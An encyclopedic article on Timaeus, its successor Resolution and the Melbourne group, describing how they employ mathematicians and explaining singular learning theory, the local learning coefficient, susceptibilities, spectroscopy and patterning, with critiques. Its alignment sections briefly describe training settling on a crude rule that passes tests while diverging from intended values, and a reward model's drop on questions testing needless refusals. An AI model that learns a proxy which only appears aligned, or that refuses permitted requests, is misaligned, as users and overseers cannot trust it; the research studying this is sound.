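# Timaeus and developmental interpretability groups as employers of mathematicians

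## What Timaeus was and why it wanted mathematicians

Timaeus was a small nonprofit research organisation that applied singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics with roots in algebraic geometry, to AI alignment. It developed alongside a research group at the University of Melbourne and paid some of its staff to prove theorems about how neural networks learn. In June 2026 its leaders and researchers joined people from the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, to found a larger nonprofit, Resolution. Timaeus no longer hires under its own name, so mathematicians who want this kind of work now apply to Resolution or to a university group.

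Planning for Timaeus began in June 2023, and *Announcing Timaeus* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) introduced it to the public on 22 October of that year. Daniel Murfet, the mathematician who headed the Melbourne group, left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, according to Murfet's own account in *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, a profile page from MATS, a fellowship programme for new alignment researchers. The merged organisation launched as Sequent in June 2026, and Clark (2026) reported the launch on 15 June in *Import AI 461*, a newsletter on AI research. It kept that name for two weeks, then became Resolution because a formal verification startup had launched as Sequent about a month before it did, as Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*.

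### Alignment, training and what goes on inside

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from researchers at Timaeus and several universities, quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that we had better be quite sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really desire.

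Modern AI systems pose a problem because nobody writes their purpose into them. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large language model has billions of them. Developers start with random values instead of choosing the parameters by hand. They then run the network on examples, measure the error in its outputs, called the loss, and adjust every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. Training repeats these steps an enormous number of times. If a network had only two parameters, one could plot the loss as height above a map, and training would be a walk downhill. That surface is called the loss landscape. For a real network it has as many dimensions as there are parameters, so nobody can draw it, but it is a well-defined mathematical object.

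A low loss shows that a network does well on its training examples, but not how it does so. A network that has memorised a table of sums and one that has learned to add may score equally well on the table yet give different answers to every sum outside it. This is a problem for alignment because a system that has learned its developers' intentions can pass the same tests as one that has learned a simpler rule that happens to agree with those intentions on the training data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that testing alone cannot give assurance about widely deployed systems, and that someone has to study their internal structure.

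Interpretability is the attempt to work out what calculations a network performs. Its best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, usually looks inside a trained network for circuits, which are small sub-calculations with a recognisable function. Developmental interpretability instead follows the network's internal structure as it forms during training. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, uses the name broadly for research on the training process, and includes probing, causal tracing and circuit analysis among its basic methods. Timaeus used it more narrowly, for studying development with tools from singular learning theory. But in its review of 2024, Timaeus pointed out that one can study development without the theory, and can also apply the theory to a network that has stopped developing.

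### Where the algebraic geometry comes in

Singular learning theory (SLT) is Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour. A Bayesian learner spreads probability over all parameter settings and, as data come in, shifts it towards those that predict the data better. Textbook statistics assumes that a single best setting exists and that the loss rises around it on all sides like a bowl. The probability then concentrates around that setting in a bell curve, and most of the classical results follow from this. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, calls this the regular case; all other cases are singular.

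Even a toy network can have a landscape that isn't shaped like a bowl. Suppose the network multiplies its input by one parameter and then by another, so that only their product matters, and suppose the correct output is always zero. Then every setting in which either parameter is zero is perfect, and on a map of the two parameters these settings form two straight lines that cross. There is no single lowest point, and at the crossing the landscape does not resemble a bowl even approximately. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Large networks have far more complex singularities for the same basic reason, which is that they pass the output of one layer of parameters into the next.

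Algebraic geometry studies the shapes defined by polynomial equations, including their singular points. Its standard tool for singular points is Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities, which guarantees a change of coordinates that puts any singularity into a simple form. Watanabe used the theorem to calculate how singular models learn. (Irving gives it as one of two inspirations for the name Resolution, the other being an algorithm in logic.) His calculation yields the local learning coefficient, or LLC, a number that Timaeus returned to constantly in its work. The LLC measures how degenerate the loss landscape is near a given parameter setting, or roughly how much room there is to change the parameters without making the loss noticeably worse. A lower LLC means more room and, in SLT's sense, a simpler solution.

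Watanabe sees several consequences for alignment. In a classical model each parameter has a definite role, so inspecting its value can show why the machine answered as it did. In a singular model the roles are not unique, and inspecting the parameters will not reveal whether the machine learned what its designer intended. As data accumulate, a singular model's probability can also shift abruptly from one region of parameter settings to a quite different one, which physicists call a phase transition. These jumps make it hard to tell whether learning has gone wrong.

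Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that training could arrive at a crude rule that matches human values only most of the time, and perhaps stay there, even when the intended behaviour is the unique best fit to the data. According to SLT, Bayesian learning trades accuracy against simplicity, and with limited data a simple, less accurate solution can beat a complicated, more accurate one. Human values are complicated, with edge cases and fine distinctions, and the crude rule may be much simpler.

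Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this argument. Most theorems in SLT concern Bayesian learning, but developers train networks by gradient descent on a single setting of the parameters. Researchers have to test by experiment whether results about Bayesian learning are a good guide to gradient descent. At the start, it was also unclear whether much of a network's structure forms in phase transitions, and the founders of Timaeus called this the strongest criticism of their programme that they knew. Four months after the launch, Timaeus reported that small networks did learn in discrete stages, though the stages did not always pass quickly when measured in training steps. The staff began to use "developmental stages", a term borrowed from biology, instead of "phase transitions".

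### A different kind of recruit

Most alignment employers were looking for people other than mathematicians. The usual alignment techniques change what a network trains on. Developers show it examples of good answers or reward it for answers that people prefer, then look at its outputs. Improving such a technique means trying many variants, so employers value people who can get the next experiment running quickly. MATS's May 2024 report, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, called these people "iterators". Safety teams at the large AI companies gave them top priority, as did technical organisations with fewer than ten staff, which ranked machine-learning engineers second. Organisations of ten to thirty gave priority to "amplifiers", who help other researchers get more done. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025 and found that demand in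 technical research still strongly favoured iterators, though most of the technical organisations expected people who invent whole new lines of research to become more valuable within two years.

Job advertisements offer limited support for this picture. Zurek (2026), in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, counted three years of AI safety and security postings on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Research was a required skill in 43% of them, software engineering in 20.7% and information security in 18.7%. The board has no label for mathematics, and a theorist's job would presumably appear under research, so the count cannot show how rare such jobs were. They were probably not common, though, since 80,000 Hours could sort thousands of vacancies without a mathematics label.

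Timaeus needed mathematicians because its programme was meant to run from pure mathematics through to machine-learning experiments, an approach its founding announcement called "full stack". For the LLC, defining the number and proving what it governs requires algebraic geometry. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a large network, so it has to be estimated using statistics. The method moves randomly among nearby parameter settings and records what happens to the loss. The estimate then has to be checked against networks simple enough to have a known answer, and engineers have to make the procedure run on models with billions of parameters. Finally, somebody has to track the number during training and work out what its changes mean. When the measurement and the theorem disagree, the fault may lie at any of these levels. A team needs engineers to produce the measurement and mathematicians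 to help tell whether a disagreement comes from a bug or a false conjecture.

Timaeus built its later tools in the same way. A susceptibility, a concept from statistical physics, is how much a measured property of part of a model responds to a small change in the data distribution. Spectroscopy was Timaeus's name for finding structure inside networks from patterns of susceptibilities. A companion method, patterning, reverses the inference to work out how to reweight the training data so that a desired structure develops.

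The founders also looked to established scientists because they believed that AI safety was short of senior researchers and mentors, and that waiting for the young people already in the field to grow into those roles would take too long. A geometry professor may not be good at fine-tuning chatbots, but SLT offers problems that start in geometry. Timaeus called the theory a "natural bridge" between alignment and the existing sciences, and planned to spend part of its time bringing scientists into alignment.

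Alignment may not need any of this mathematics, since trial and error brought machine learning to its present state with almost no theory of why its methods work. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue otherwise by comparing machine learning to the steam engine, which also began as tinkering. As engineers pushed it to extreme pressures and temperatures, people died, and making it safe came to require thermodynamics. The comparison gives a reason to expect that alignment will need some theory, but much less reason to think that SLT is that theory or that it will be ready in time. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also grant that the degree of understanding safety requires may be intractable.

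AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics during 2026, which raised a new doubt about whether people should be doing the proving. In its founding post, Resolution still saw a case for paying human theorists, because if machines can produce proofs and experiments in bulk, the scarce skill is knowing which theorems are worth proving, which definitions to choose, and whether the output amounts to progress. Theory is also a strict filter, since a proof rules out more false results than an experiment does. This argument supports employing mathematicians of proven judgement, but it does not obviously extend to a new graduate whose main asset is technical skill.

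### Three meanings of "employing mathematicians"

The phrase covers three arrangements. Timaeus's last hiring notice, which had a first deadline of 30 April 2026, included a version of each.

Timaeus accepted degrees in mathematics, physics, computer science or machine learning for its research scientist and research engineer posts. But a mathematics graduate who joined as an engineer would have spent the week building experiment pipelines and scaling them to increasingly large models. The number of mathematics graduates on the staff is therefore a poor measure of how much mathematics anybody there was doing.

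Timaeus wanted to hire a theorist to extend the foundations of SLT, someone "comfortable proving theorems", and would consider graduates in mathematical physics or theoretical computer science as well as mathematics. This was one of three profiles for research scientists, and the only one focused on proving theorems. The others were an experimentalist and a specialist in the statistical sampling on which the measurements depend.

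The remaining arrangement is funding academics who stay in their posts. Timaeus said in the same notice that it was launching a Research Fellows Program for tenured faculty and senior researchers who wanted to contribute while keeping their positions, though it named no stipend there. The program is distinct from ordinary collaboration: the 2023 announcement listed many collaborators, including a statistician and several doctoral students at Melbourne, but being listed did not make them employees. Simon Pepin Lehalleur, named first on the 2025 position paper, held a post at the University of Amsterdam and had support from the European Research Council. The announcement listed Murfet as research director of Timaeus, and he remained a working mathematician at the University of Melbourne until early 2025, more than a year later.

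Resolution still offers at least two of these routes. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution invites theorists to apply for its research scientist positions and sets aside a small budget for regranting, part of which it plans to spend on alignment research outside the organization. A mathematician in a university department might in principle receive some of that money without joining the staff.

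## The mathematics used in the work and what it has produced

Most of the research at Timaeus builds on one result, Watanabe's formula for how a Bayesian learner divides its probability among competing solutions. Getting from that formula to a measurement on a language model takes several steps, which require different kinds of expertise.

### Watanabe's formula

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as regular if different parameter settings always give different predictions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. The second condition means roughly that a small step in any direction changes the predictions at a measurable rate. All other models are singular, including neural networks, which meet neither condition. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, gives a new parameter setting that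 computes the same function. If a neuron's outgoing connections are all zero, its incoming ones can take any value without changing the function.

A Bayesian learner with n examples gives each parameter setting w a weight of φ(w) exp(−n Lₙ(w)), where φ is the probability of w before any data came in and Lₙ is the average loss on the examples. The sum of these weights over a region is Z, and the region's free energy is F = −log Z. The region with the lowest free energy holds the most probability. Computing Z directly would mean integrating over as many dimensions as there are parameters. Watanabe proved that for large n one can do without the integral, because the free energy around a best setting w₀ is approximately

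F ≈ n Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

and the remaining error stays bounded as n grows. The first term measures fit, and it grows in proportion to the data. The second is a charge for complexity, which grows much more slowly. Its coefficient λ is the learning coefficient, and when the calculation covers only the neighbourhood of w₀, λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. The whole number m is the multiplicity, which makes a smaller correction and none at all when m is 1.

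λ also has a geometric meaning. Take all the settings near w₀ whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than a tolerance ε, and measure the volume they fill. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks like ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor when m is greater than 1. For a regular model with d parameters the answer is λ = d/2. The loss near the minimum is a bowl that rises with the square of the distance, so staying within the tolerance confines each parameter to a range proportional to √ε. Multiplying d such ranges together gives ε^(d/2). Each parameter that the data pin down in this way adds one half to λ, and a parameter with no effect on the loss adds nothing. This is why *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes the LLC as a count of the functionally relevant parameters.

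λ can also take values in between, even in models with a single parameter. Suppose the excess loss is w² in one model and w⁴ in another. It stays below ε as long as w is within ε^(1/2) of zero in the first model and ε^(1/4) in the second, so λ is 1/2 in the first and 1/4 in the second. With a tolerance of 0.0001, w can range from −0.01 to 0.01 in the first model and from −0.1 to 0.1 in the second, which is ten times as wide. At n = 1,000,000, log n is about 13.8, so the penalty λ log n is about 6.9 for the first model and 3.5 for the second. If both fit equally well, this difference multiplies the odds in favour of the second, flatter model by about 32. A better fit of just 0.0000035 per example would cancel this modest advantage, because the fit term sums over all million examples.

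Nobody needs algebraic geometry to get this far. Calculus and a good course in Bayesian statistics will do.

### Resolving a singularity

With several parameters, the volume is still easy to work out if the excess loss is a product of powers of separate coordinates. Each coordinate then gives a candidate value (h + 1)/(2k), where 2k is its power in the loss and h is its power in the factor by which the coordinates stretch or shrink volume. The smallest candidate is λ, and m is the number of coordinates that tie for it. The earlier toy network, whose output depends only on the product of two parameters, a and b, and should always be zero, has excess loss a²b². Its coordinates don't stretch or shrink volume, so h is 0 and both give 1/2. Hence λ = 1/2 and m = 2, whereas a regular model with two parameters would have λ = 1. Lau and colleagues use the example of the loss w₁²w₂⁴, which has candidates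 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4.

Most losses are sums, which need a change of coordinates first. Even for the ordinary bowl a² + b², this step is needed. The substitution a = u, b = uv turns the loss into u²(1 + v²) and multiplies areas by a factor of u. The bracket is never zero, so it does not affect the exponent. Thus 2k = 2, h = 1, and λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which is the expected value, d/2. (The mirror-image substitution covers the directions this one misses.) Geometers call this change of coordinates a blow-up. By Hironaka's theorem, a finite sequence of blow-ups brings any analytic loss into product form. The theorem also implies that λ is always rational, which is not apparent from its definition as a scaling exponent.

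Exact values of the LLC are known only for certain families of networks. The best understood are deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by one matrix after another. *From Global to Local* (2025) gives a formula for the LLC at any perfect setting of such a network, in terms of the ranks of its matrices and of their products. The argument uses representation theory as well as geometry. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) extends the analysis to three-layer networks with ReLU units, a simple and common kind of nonlinear neuron. A doctorate in algebraic geometry is direct preparation for this sort of work.

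### Estimating what nobody can calculate

For other networks, researchers estimate the LLC. Lau and colleagues derived the estimator from the free energy:

estimate of λ = nβ × [average of Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w₀)], with β = 1/log n

The average runs over random settings w near w₀. The probability of drawing a setting is proportional to exp(−nβLₙ(w) − γ|w − w₀|²/2), so settings with low loss are more likely, and the constant γ keeps w close to w₀. If the loss hardly rises under these perturbations, the estimate is low. We can check the formula on the one-parameter examples, leaving γ out. The average excess loss is 1/(2nβ) for w² and 1/(4nβ) for w⁴, and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2 and 1/4 respectively.

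Drawing the settings is the hard part. Lau and colleagues used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with noise. Each step computes the slope of the loss on a small batch of examples, moves the parameters slightly downhill, pulls them slightly back towards w₀, and adds a random jolt. A draw takes about as much computation as one training step. Whether the draws follow the intended distribution is an open statistical question. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), by three researchers at Resolution, acknowledges that SGLD with a constant step size has a bias that does not vanish, and that the usual guarantees of convergence rest on assumptions that singular models probably violate.

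Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where the correct value is known from theory, and found it accurate. But the test leaves out the worst kinds of degeneracy. *From Global to Local* points out that the learning coefficient of a deep linear network is always half the number of directions that lead away from the set of perfect settings. In other networks it can be lower than that.

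Their other experiments had no known answer to compare with. They trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on a standard collection of small photographs. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each lowered the LLC and raised accuracy on new images. Most runs ended with a training loss close to zero, so the loss could not have been used to distinguish these networks.

### Stages in training

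*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) applied the theory to a network small enough for exact calculation. The network compresses six inputs into two dimensions and then reconstructs them, and its solutions look like polygons with one corner for each represented input. The pentagon leaves out one input and has λ = 7 and a loss of 0.06874. The hexagon has λ = 8.5 and a loss of 0.04819. Its extra corner fixes three more parameters, two weights and a bias, each of which adds a half to λ. With these values, the first two terms of Watanabe's formula favour the pentagon up to roughly 450 examples and the hexagon beyond that. A variant of the pentagon has a loss of 0.06180 but the same λ as the hexagon, so by this calculation it never beats the hexagon.

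That is a Bayesian phase transition. Developers would rather know about changes during training, the "dynamical" transitions of the title. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues looked for these in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024) by tracking the LLC through the training of small transformers, including a language model with about 3 million parameters. In-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict what comes next, emerged in discrete stages. Carroll, a co-author, stressed in a companion post that these stages can be found from the local geometry without tailoring the method to the model or the data.

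Similar results followed for other small systems. In transformers that learn to sort lists, Timaeus found that stages in the LLC matched shifts in the models' behaviour and circuits. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extended the theory to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Regret, the gap between the reward the system gets and the best available, takes the place of the loss. In a gridworld, a simple maze-like environment, regret fell while the LLC rose, both in sudden steps, a pattern the paper calls "opposing staircases". The worry that training may settle for a simple but less aligned solution therefore applies to reinforcement learning too.

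Someone with a physics degree will find this part of the work familiar, since it uses the same trade-off between energy and entropy that explains why ice melts. By the end of 2024, Timaeus had extended LLC estimation to models with billions of parameters, an engineering achievement it attributed to advances in sampling and in choosing the sampler's settings.

### Susceptibilities

Susceptibilities became the main tool for looking inside language models because they give many numbers, whereas the LLC gives only one for a whole network or a whole component of it. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced them and appeared in 2026 at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

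Start with the data distribution q and mix in a small share h of some other distribution q′, for instance computer code or legal text. Choose an observable φ, which can be any quantity that depends on the parameters, and write ⟨φ⟩ₕ for its average over the Bayesian learner's settings after the mixing. The susceptibility is the rate at which this average responds, divided by nβ:

χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩ₕ/dh at h = 0, which equals −Cov(φ, ΔL)

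Here ΔL is the loss on q′ minus the loss on q, and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together. Mixing in new data multiplies the weight of each parameter setting by exp(−nβhΔL), up to normalisation, so settings that do badly on the new data lose weight. The average of φ moves only if φ tends to be high or low on those settings. The equality makes the idea practical because one can predict the response to new data from the random draws already taken, without sampling again. Physicists use the same relation to calculate a magnet's response to a weak field from its fluctuations without one.

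Baker and colleagues chose φ to be the rise in loss when only one component's parameters change. They could use a single token (a word or piece of a word) in a particular context as q′. After they subtract the average, a negative result suggests that the component helps to predict that token in that context, which they call expression, and a positive result suggests that it works against the prediction, which they call suppression.

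They tried this on a language model with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets, computed the susceptibility of every head to every token, and used principal component analysis to look for the main patterns of variation. The largest pattern was nearly the same in all heads and separated the starts of words from their ends. It accounted for 95.34% of the variance in the first layer and 99.14% in the second. The next largest separated all the heads in the induction circuit from all the others, and it did so in four models that the team had trained separately. The induction circuit is a known group of heads that continue a phrase the way it continued earlier in the text. A weaker third pattern partly matched heads known to predict closing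 brackets.

Recovering a known circuit without looking for it is good evidence that the method detects something real. But the part that reveals the circuit accounts for only 1.83% of the variance in the first layer and 0.39% in the second, so the conclusion depends on careful sampling. Baker and colleagues name sampling quality as their main limitation.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) tracked susceptibilities in the same small model during training. It plotted the tokens with UMAP, a technique that flattens high-dimensional data into a picture, and described the resulting shape in terms of an animal's body. One axis ran from general expression to general suppression, and the induction circuit appeared as layers from back to belly. The picture also showed a previously unknown structure, the "spacing fin", which counts spaces and similar tokens. Models with different random starting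 points developed in much the same way. UMAP can distort distances, so the anatomical descriptions are best used as a guide to what to test.

Physics is the most natural training for inventing such tools, and statistics for checking them. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) has since applied the definition to networks that learn from physical data.

### Spectroscopy and sparse autoencoders

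In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) probe a model with tokens in context, much as a chemist shines light on a molecule and learns its structure from the frequencies it absorbs. They break the data distribution down into modes, which are patterns in what tends to follow what, and show theoretically that a token's susceptibilities are a weighted sum of the model's responses to these modes. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore have similar susceptibilities. This requires linear algebra, chiefly the singular value decomposition.

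They tested this on Pythia-14M, an openly available language model with 14 million parameters. They took 780,000 tokens in context, 60,000 from each of 13 text collections, and linked each token to its nearest neighbours by susceptibility. They then searched for groups with many links inside and few leading out, and found 510. Some groups separate different uses of one symbol, such as asterisks for multiplication and asterisks for italics. Others bring different tokens together, such as letters used as variables after a multiplication sign. Claude Opus 4.5 labelled the groups, and the researchers reviewed the labels. In a random sample of 30 groups, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90% of their members.

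The best-known tool for finding such patterns is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It works from the activity itself, whereas spectroscopy works from how the model would respond to different data. Gordon and colleagues found that 259 of their 510 groups (50.8%) had a matching autoencoder feature, but they warn against making too much of this figure. The features came from a larger model, Pythia-70M, because none were available for the 14M model. Autoencoders also normally assign several features to one token, while the grouping puts each token in at most one group. The overlap shows that two quite different methods find some of the same patterns, but not whether the unmatched groups are discoveries, artefacts, or patterns for which the autoencoders had no single feature.

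Spectroscopy on billion-parameter models has so far been mainly a check on results from the small one. Gordon and colleagues recomputed the susceptibilities in Pythia models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found that the 510 groups were still much more cohesive than random sets of tokens. But when they searched the larger models afresh, they found only 241 to 358 groups. A larger model presumably recognises more patterns, so the drop probably reflects noisier measurements and the difficulty of sampling in more dimensions. They acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated the method on a frontier model.

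Most of the obstacles are engineering problems. The original method needs a separate set of samples for every component, so larger models require more computation. A related tool from Timaeus, the Bayesian influence function, uses a covariance to estimate how a training example affects the trained model. Hoogland writes in *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform* that it works better than older methods on large models but worse on large datasets.

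### Running the inference backwards

*Patterning* (2026) introduced the method of the same name, using small models and synthetic tasks. The method arranges the susceptibilities in a matrix, with a row for each behaviour and a column for each training example. The matrix's pseudo-inverse then gives the smallest reweighting of the examples that should produce the desired change in behaviour.

The first practical test, by Wang and colleagues, used a reward model with 9 billion parameters. Reward models score a chatbot's answers during training, and they tend to prefer long and heavily formatted ones. The team computed weights for 74,508 pairs of preferred and rejected answers and retrained the model with them. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the hard part of a standard benchmark, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. It fell by 14.0 points on the easy part, where the correct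 answer has the more elaborate style. The intervention therefore reduced the bias but barely changed overall accuracy.

As a side effect, accuracy dropped by 44.1 points on the easy questions that test whether a model answers requests it has no reason to refuse. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. When they set the weights of those pairs back to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank to 13.3 points. This is perhaps the most convincing part of the paper, because the retraining could have shown their explanation to be wrong.

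The nearest competitor, SteerRM, uses sparse autoencoders and needs no retraining. Its best reported gain on the hard part is 13.2 points, compared with 14.2 for patterning, on a different reward model. For patterning, computing the susceptibilities alone took about 2,000 hours on one Nvidia B200 processor. Some of that computation can be reused, since the same weights raised accuracy on the hard part by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter model of the same family and by 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one. In a model from the Llama family, the gain was only 2.8 points. The researchers took their target from the same benchmark they used to measure success, and they consulted the second benchmark when choosing their settings, so neither was a clean test.

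### What the critics say

On 19 November 2023, four weeks after Timaeus announced itself, *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) argued that SLT does not explain why neural networks generalise, or do well on examples they have not seen. Its counterexample is a Bayesian learning machine with 15 parameters that can represent only polynomials of degree four. Such a polynomial has five coefficients, so the machine has more parameters than it needs and SLT applies to it, but this does not make it good at predicting anything. The machine is biased towards polynomials produced by especially degenerate parameter settings, and which polynomials those are depends on how its designer mapped the parameters to the coefficients.

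One commenter answered that in this machine many settings encode the zero function and many encode other simple functions, so finding which has the lowest learning coefficient takes a calculation. This is true, but it rather supports Skalse's case, because SLT describes how to calculate which functions a network is biased towards, and whether that bias suits the real world is a separate matter. Another reply, *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, largely grants that there is a gap between what SLT currently covers and what people want from it, such as an account of generalisation from finite data. Foré complains that Skalse should have announced the gap at the start, and that the alternative Skalse prefers is itself learning theory for singular models. Skalse's objection is strong against anyone who offers SLT as the explanation of deep learning's success, but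 much weaker against the use of the LLC and susceptibilities as measuring instruments, which is how Timaeus mostly used them.

*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a later post, criticizes the mathematics on other grounds. Watanabe's formula is exact only in the limit of infinite data, and in a network with very many parameters the error at any realistic amount of data could be enormous. The theory also assumes that singularities are exact. Suppose the excess loss is w⁴ + 0.0001w². Strictly, λ is 1/2, because the w² term is larger when |w| is below 0.01. But a learner needs roughly a hundred million examples to distinguish such small values of w, and until then it will behave as if λ were about 1/4. Real loss landscapes probably contain many near-singularities of this kind. In practice, researchers estimate λ at a chosen scale, which gives a usable number but not quite the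 λ in the theorem.

Another difficulty is the gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge. The LLC and susceptibilities partly avoid it because they do not require training to be Bayesian. They use a Bayesian distribution around a finished or partly trained network as a probe. Experiments also provide a partial answer. The LLC of ResNet18 changed with the settings of gradient descent, and weights from a Bayesian calculation changed what a reward model learned when it was retrained by gradient descent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their intervention was far too large for the linear approximation behind it, and that its success is an empirical finding that does not follow from the theory.

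The toughest examination of this work has come from outside these groups, in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), which studied Pythia-1B at 154 points in its training. These computer scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles, first identified the components that the model uses to match brackets, by interfering with them and observing the effect on its predictions. Only then did they measure the geometry around all 144 of the model's components. They found that standard SGLD sampling moves each parameter by several times its typical size, far enough to change the model's predictions. Estimates from a sampler that strays this far do not describe the neighbourhood of the trained network. A pull back towards the trained parameters can prevent the straying, but a pull strong enough to do so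 produces samples that carry no information about the loss.

When Ji and colleagues confined their measurements to the region where predictions hold steady, ordinary curvature accounted for almost all of the estimate, and the next correction was 0.032% of it. The estimate did not settle on one value, because it counts directions steeper than a threshold and there was no natural place to put the threshold. Watanabe's theory is useful where curvature is a poor guide, which was not the case in this region.

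Geometry and function corresponded. After adjustment for the model's general progress, changes in a component's curvature and changes in the effect of deleting it had a median correlation of 0.51. But pairing a component's curvature with the typical deletion effect across the whole model gave 0.50, so most of the agreement was a shared trend. At the end of training, the ranking of components by geometry correlated at 0.64 with their ranking by deletion effect on artificial bracket strings, but at only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. These results concern one model and essentially one task, but they are still the most careful evidence on whether the instruments work at this scale, and are worth reading for anyone applying for a job in the field.

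The same study is relevant to the long-standing doubt about whether structure forms in phase transitions. Pythia-1B learned to match brackets gradually and incompletely, and the curvature of its components rose and fell largely together. Many small transitions at different times could add up to a smooth curve, but that explanation is hard to refute, so it is weak without independent evidence of the small transitions. The clearest stepwise transitions so far come from toy models and gridworlds.

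### Mathematics still to do

Several of these weaknesses are research problems for people with the right background. The most geometrical work is on why the loss landscape should reveal anything about the computation inside a network. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) studies Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer program, and hypothesizes that the geometry of a program's singularity encodes the program's structure. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) adds theorems about susceptibilities and compares them with experiments on two universal machines, after smoothing out the machines' discrete steps. The slides *Exceptional Expectations* (2025) connect averages such as the susceptibility to the exceptional divisor, the new surface that a blow-up puts in place of a singular point. An algebraic geometer could start on problems like these without having trained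 a network, but the work is still a long way from being relevant to a deployed chatbot.

Statisticians have more urgent problems to work on. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that the susceptibility estimator converges to the right value in a suitable limit, but nobody has a good account of its error with finite data. Patterning also depends on the pseudo-inverse of the estimated matrix, which can be inaccurate even when the matrix is estimated well. Ridge regularisation, a standard remedy, has the right theoretical guarantees, but the team did not investigate whether it would change their results. Given the findings of Ji and colleagues, the most valuable contribution might be a sampler that stays where a large model's predictions are stable and still provides information about the loss. Building one calls for a probabilist who can write efficient code, or one who works closely with an engineer.

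## The University of Melbourne group and other academic bases

Timaeus's first theory and many of its first collaborators came from the School of Mathematics and Statistics at the University of Melbourne. Daniel Murfet, a geometer, and Susan Wei, a statistician, had worked on Watanabe's theory there with their students for some years before Murfet saw a use for it in alignment.

### A geometer and a statistician

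In a 2024 interview with Daniel Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet said he had spent decades on derived categories, an abstract way of organising the algebra attached to a geometric shape, and on the mathematics of string theory. He then spent several years on linear logic, which tracks how often an argument uses each assumption. His staff profile at the University of Melbourne lists five papers from 2015 to 2018, none of them about machine learning.

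Murfet had followed deep learning as a spectator since about 2012. He was persuaded that it had real scientific content by AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, and by an early paper by Hestness and colleagues on scaling laws, the regular way in which a network's error falls as its training data grow. He wanted to enter the field using mathematics he already knew, and opened Watanabe's textbook *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*. He thought its claim that geometry helps with statistics could not be true and put the book away, but came back to it later. The people then working on SLT were Watanabe, his students and a few collaborators, mostly in Japan, along with Shaowei Lin, who had written a doctoral thesis on it in the United States.

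Wei joined Melbourne in 2018 after posts in Lausanne and Minnesota. A university profile describes her as a classically trained statistician who has "reinvented herself as a deep learning researcher" since arriving. In *Deep Learning Is Singular, and That's Good* (2023), Wei, Murfet and four colleagues point out that a standard approximation in Bayesian statistics breaks down for neural networks. The approximation treats the landscape around the best setting as a bowl and divides by the determinant of the Hessian, the matrix that records how steeply the bowl curves in each direction. If the landscape is flat in even one direction, the determinant is zero and the division is impossible. They also observe that SLT had made little headway in the theory of deep learning, and offer the paper as an invitation to work on it.

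The connection with alignment came from Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student in London who later co-founded Timaeus. He wrote to Murfet to ask what SLT could contribute to alignment. Murfet overlooked the first email, and when Gietelink Oldenziel persisted, Murfet answered that he didn't think SLT was useful for it. The alignment research that made sense to him as a mathematician, such as Vanessa Kosoy's and Scott Garrabrant's, seemed far from statistics.

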